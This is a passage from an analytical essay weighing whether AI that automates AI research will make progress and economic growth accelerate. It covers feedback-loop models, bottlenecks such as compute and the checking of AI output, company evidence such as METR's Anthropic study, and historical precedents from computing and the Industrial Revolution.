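If efficiency grows tenfold, the reported 9 per cent is already enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The finding that it is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a best guess that a modest change in one input would reverse.

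Another weak assumption is that better algorithms are as good as more computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If a new method helps only at a scale that nobody can yet reach, an AI that invents such methods quickly will soon have to wait for more chips. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more computing every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different methods.

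### A strengthening loop, and what could stop it

The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 clearly helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research. Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by Claude models with those made by human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

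Even if the loop passed the threshold, it could later fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two procedures that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating all the computing used by that procedure would only halve the total, as with Brooks's limit on programming tools. Some procedures also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

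Acceleration could also be narrow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of the work of making algorithms faster. The loop might therefore run quickly on algorithms, mathematics and code while AI remained mediocre at work that is harder to check. AI research would then accelerate, but this might have little effect on national productivity.

Computing power may be the most important limit, since both training and experiments need it. Money limits its supply, because spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. Local opposition does too, and led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

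### Several loops at once

AI can improve itself not only through better algorithms but also by helping engineers design better chips and by earning money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses these feedback loops together. Some run between fields of research, as when better chips make software research faster. Others run through the economy, as when higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

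Fields that speed up each other's progress can sustain acceleration together even when none could alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes further software discoveries 0.6 per cent faster and chip discoveries 0.5 per cent faster, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips makes further chip discoveries 0.6 per cent faster and software discoveries 0.5 per cent faster. Neither field can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is above the threshold. With more fields, economists put all these effects in a table and calculate from it a number called the dominant eigenvalue, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to be sustained.

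In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because with chips and electric motors the slow part was usually the work that the new technology did not reach.

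The six years illustrate that small amounts of automation elsewhere could matter a great deal, but they are poor evidence about timing. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities to estimate when the economic loops are added, and there is little direct evidence on how much extra output each gain in capability brings. The money loop does exist within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors have paid for most of the spending so far.

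Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds of each loop being enough by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. These are judgements, and they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the simulation, so they are not independent support for it. The loop that Forethought considers most likely to be enough needs factories, which take years to build, while software could improve within months.

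In a review of research on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. They add that automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

### What AI companies report

The most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies, and it conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had been rising steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional computing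 and investment.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one lab (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

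These accounts may all be correct. Design software was a major factor in every chip of the 1990s, but it did not by itself make chips improve ever faster. Kavukcuoglu could be right that AI contributes a great deal while the company's capability measure keeps rising at its old rate, because the next improvement is also getting harder to find. The AI Futures Project's estimate concerns a single lab, and another company could lag behind that lab.

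DeepMind's October report is the most useful of the three for judging acceleration, because it compares a rate of progress with the same rate in earlier periods. However, the company was measuring itself, and the report came out before the remarks that seem to contradict it. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, research at one lab is faster than it would be without AI. Self-sustaining acceleration would require more than that, because each further gain in capability would have to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

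Companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives some research teams more labour and others more computing, to see which of the two is holding research back. A cheaper version would use AI workers as the extra labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still.

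## Where AI resembles earlier computing and where it differs

Forecasts of what AI will do usually rest on a comparison with some earlier technology, and the obvious one is computing since 1970:

| Setting | What became cheap | What improved | Did a growth rate rise? | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | Calculation, including the simulation and layout of new chips | Computing per dollar | Yes, from about 1985 to 2004 | Heat, and ever more research for each step |
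| American business | Computers, software and networks | Output per hour | Yes, by about 1.5 points a year from 1995 to 2004 | A firm can replace an old way of working only once |
| Weather forecasting | Calculation | Accuracy | No, until a jump after 2022 that may or may not last | Small errors that grow from day to day |
| Protein structure | Calculation | Accuracy of predicted shapes | Yes, for about four years to 2020 | The top of the scale |
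| Oil exploration | Mapping of underground rock | Choice of where to drill | No clear rise | The easy wells ran out |
| Research collaboration | Sending messages and data | Joint papers and university patents | No lasting rise | Every university was soon connected |
| Science as a whole | Calculation and communication | Hard to measure | None found before 2026 | Harder problems and slow experiments |

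*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about the history of technological change, and much less about the technology. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who saw coal output doubling at regular intervals and took this for a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but regular doubling does not imply such a result. History is only part of the dispute, though, because AI may also differ from earlier computing in ways that would change the outcome.

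### Helping workers or replacing them

Computers mostly made workers faster, while AI might do the whole job. Nordhaus made this distinction with the example of pilots and drones. An accountant with a spreadsheet gets more done in a day, but a growing firm eventually has to hire another accountant. If software can do the accounts on its own, the firm only has to buy more computing as it grows.

AI differs from earlier computing less than it seems to, because machines have long been replacing people one task at a time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide the economy into tasks that either a person or a machine can do, and count a task as automated once the machine is cheaper. By their estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950,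 total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown 87 per cent less. Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because the machine and the person cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do.

These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". But if the figures are roughly right, machines took over about half of all tasks in seventy years without speeding up growth. To have a different effect, AI would have to take over nearly all the remaining tasks, or take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

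In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will do everything better than people, because the answer determines whether any jobs will remain. The blogger suggests AI could get there if companies pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. This argument leaves out cost. If a robot nurses as well as a person but costs three times as much per hour, the hospital will keep its nurses. This objection gets weaker as AI gets cheaper, though, and the price of AI has been falling very fast.

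### The industries that computers left alone

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, went through four large American industries and asked what had been holding each of them back:

- Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of local rules on land use. Estate agents still took nearly 6 per cent of the price of most homes, although Dourado had expected the internet to break their hold on the market.
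- Energy companies that want to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a power line face years of permits and lawsuits.
- Transport had a government that opposed smaller crews on freight trains, and a fifty-year-old ban on supersonic flight over land.
- Health care had clinical trials whose cost had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, by one account.

Computers solved none of these problems, and Dourado sees little reason to think AI will. The one industry he is sure AI will disrupt is media, which is perhaps 2 per cent of the world economy.

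Dourado is less convincing about the surge of 1995 to 2004, which he attributes more to trade with China than to computers. The gains in American shops and warehouses, and in the industries that used computers most, suggest otherwise. He also admits he has been wrong about technology before. As a teenager he watched an online video at about one frame per second and decided the idea would never work. He adds that he would have been right to say only that online video would never contribute much to economic growth.

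Charles Jones of Stanford, who also worked on the study of falling research productivity, makes a more general version of the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even if a computer can do them almost instantly.

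Jones and Tonetti work out how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that those tasks account for now, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one makes up for a lack of another. (In Nordhaus's model the elasticity was between computers and labour.) Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. The formula gives:

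| What machines do without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4-fold |
| 95% of everything | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the country at most a few per cent richer. All of these effects are one-time increases in the level of output, so growth would eventually return to a pace set by the remaining tasks. The results in the table also depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.3, the last 5 per cent of tasks severely limit output, but at 0.75, output grows 8,000-fold before those tasks stop it.

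Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate of American business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. This faster version looks too optimistic, because it starts from growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

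In the slower version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always have to do 3 per cent of tasks. Much later, growth explodes if machines do everything, but otherwise sinks towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If the model is right, nobody can tell from the growth figures of the 2020s which outcome is coming.

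Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task, but a firm held up by one task has good reason to aim its research at that task. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself and digital workers that a company can multiply by buying chips. These are fair criticisms, though Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

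In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, agrees that weak links will remain but expects them to be things like energy instead of people. The blogger thinks robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks. Rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night is a big step beyond such tasks, and Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing both for decades.

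### Who checks the work

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, May 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, who worked on the studies of long-distance research teams, argues that AI also creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Personal computers and the web sped up calculation and the search for information. Someone might type a wrong number into a spreadsheet, but its arithmetic was reliable, and a document found online was the same as the one in the library. People could therefore use the faster method and trust the result.

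AI produces the finished text or code itself, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Somebody who will have to answer for the result must check it, and that takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

net gain = time saved in producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right

Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a document, and AI drafts one in a minute. If checking the draft takes an hour, the lawyer works about four times as fast. If checking takes three hours, the lawyer works about a third faster, and if it takes five, the job takes longer than it did without AI. Since drafting already takes only a minute, a faster AI would save little more time unless it also shortened the checking.

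Frey finds this pattern in experiments. In customer support, where the work is standardised and mistakes are easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent, and by much more for beginners. Experienced programmers using AI on their own software became 19 per cent slower, largely because they spent so much time instructing it, waiting for it and correcting it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court document with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers noticed. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and then run short of people who know enough to check the work.

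*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) combines Frey's concern with Jones's. It describes checking as the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that people must oversee prevents explosive growth. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, but by their formula output would still rise about sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.3.

Frey is only partly right that earlier tools avoided the problem. When chip designers let software choose the logic gates, checking became the larger part of the work, though engineers were mostly looking for their own mistakes rather than things the software had invented. The chip industry still improved very quickly while doing all this checking.

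The time people spend checking AI output will probably also change. The programmers who slowed down were using the AI of early 2025, and later surveys report gains, though from people judging their own work. In mathematics, a program can check a proof without human help. The amount of checking also depends on how reliable the tool is. If it makes a mistake in one document out of ten, somebody has to read them all, but if it makes one in ten thousand, occasional checks may be enough. The need for checking will probably stay high longest where a single mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine or when an AI agent can move money on its own.

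### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

AI could avoid some of these bottlenecks by speeding up invention. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for research, like the microscope, so it should do more for growth than a single invention like the light bulb. They looked at patents, what companies tell investors, what people ask AI about, and case studies from finance, health care, the information sector and electricity generation. This is good evidence that researchers use AI, but weaker evidence that they discover more because of it.

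Baily and colleagues add that today's productivity growth already includes the benefits of earlier computing, which are fading. If earlier computing's contribution to annual growth fell by 0.3 percentage points while AI added 0.3 points, productivity growth would stay the same and AI would appear to have had no effect.

Many earlier technologies also helped people invent things. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that electricity, engines, computers and the internet arrived one after another, and that many of them automated part of research. Yet average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. It may have taken all those inventions just to sustain that rate. To raise it, AI would have to do much more of the research than a microscope or a simulation program did.

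METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found signs of this within AI research. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, but since October 2025 they have been gaining about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the extra speed. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

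This is acceleration in the strict sense, and it has lasted a year, but its size is uncertain. The statistical margin is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. The record score on Epoch AI's public index rose by 12 points between June and November, about the same pace. That is weak confirmation, because the period is short, the June score was imprecise and the new record belongs to an Anthropic model.

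Most tests in METR's analysis have clear goals and checkable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. If AI helps only with the parts of research that are easy to check, the other parts will limit how fast research moves.

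### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to affect the economy much as earlier technologies did. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly, because each stage has its own speed limit.

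The speed of progress in AI models is therefore not evidence for or against the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that people who adopted the view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. The view should be tested by how quickly organisations change. So far the results fit it, since most firms in the 2026 survey of executives were using AI but had noticed no effect on productivity.

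Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the theory holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. If METR is right about Anthropic, something like this may have started there. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because adoption would still take time.

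Kapoor and colleagues also want to reduce the bottlenecks. Dourado warns that growth will stay slow unless clinical trials, among other things, become more cost-effective. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they have started a research organisation to study such questions. If they and others succeed, AI's effects may arrive sooner than the history of earlier technologies suggests.

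### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. Their argument is based on growth in the amount of thinking that goes into research. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make it three times as effective, and improvements made after the main training roughly triple its effectiveness again.

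Such growth might go unnoticed until AI contributes about as much research effort as people do. Suppose human effort is 100 units and grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI contributes 1 unit and grows tenfold a year. The total goes from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two, when the two contributions are about equal, and more than 1,100 after three.

Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort grew by 4 per cent a year over the past century, or about 50-fold in total. To make the same relative progress again in a tenth of the time, effort would have to start at ten times today's level and then grow 50-fold within a decade, ending at about 500 times today's level. The number of human researchers could not grow that much in a decade, but AI research effort could reach that level in less than three years if it grew tenfold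 a year. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, which is generous, since many of them would duplicate each other's work.

It also assumes that thinking is what limits research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields such as mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. The proofs of 2026 fit this expectation well. But a century of progress in the usual sense includes new medicines, power stations and aircraft, which people have to build and test.

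### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Computing has never permanently raised economic growth, but the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. According to the economist Steven Landsburg, quoted in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), nearly everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year for most of history. About two hundred years ago, incomes in the West began to grow by around 0.75% a year, and growth later sped up.

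The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson have found that much of the faster growth in England came from a decline in the importance of land. People had heated their homes with wood and worked with horses. Both needed land, and the supply of land was fixed. Coal and steam engines needed very little of it. If AI and robots similarly made labour less important, production could grow without waiting for more people. Computers since 1970 have not done this, so on this view their record is a poor guide to what AI will do.

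The argument is good, but it depends on AI replacing labour widely, and labour has far more uses than land had. So far, workers' share of income has not fallen sharply. The Industrial Revolution was also slow. Incomes growing at three quarters of a per cent a year take more than ninety years to double, and steam power had little effect on British growth for decades. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a better precedent for a lasting rise in the growth rate than for a sudden one.

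Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks that people looking for guidance on AI should consider more than one favourite episode. He would give equal weight to electrification, the early end of the computer boom, and the great boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology. If growth can rise a great deal without a major invention, and can fail to stay higher after one, we can't learn much about AI from any single precedent.

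### What the forecasters expect

Forecasts for AI often measure different things, which makes them look further apart than they are. Jason Furman, forecasting the economy, expects productivity to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, only slightly faster than it has since 2019. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast what AI will be able to do in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts could be right for a few years if the new abilities took time to spread.

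The AI Futures Project has changed its dates considerably. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. All the members then came to expect one in 2027 because of METR's study of Anthropic. Changing a forecast when better evidence arrives is reasonable, but this one now depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single company.

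Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil nevertheless sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap is not huge and that either probability is high enough to justify serious planning.

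Kokotajlo and Erdil differ more clearly in their predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Controlling robots may matter more for economic growth than playing games, because many of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect to hold the economy back involve physical work.
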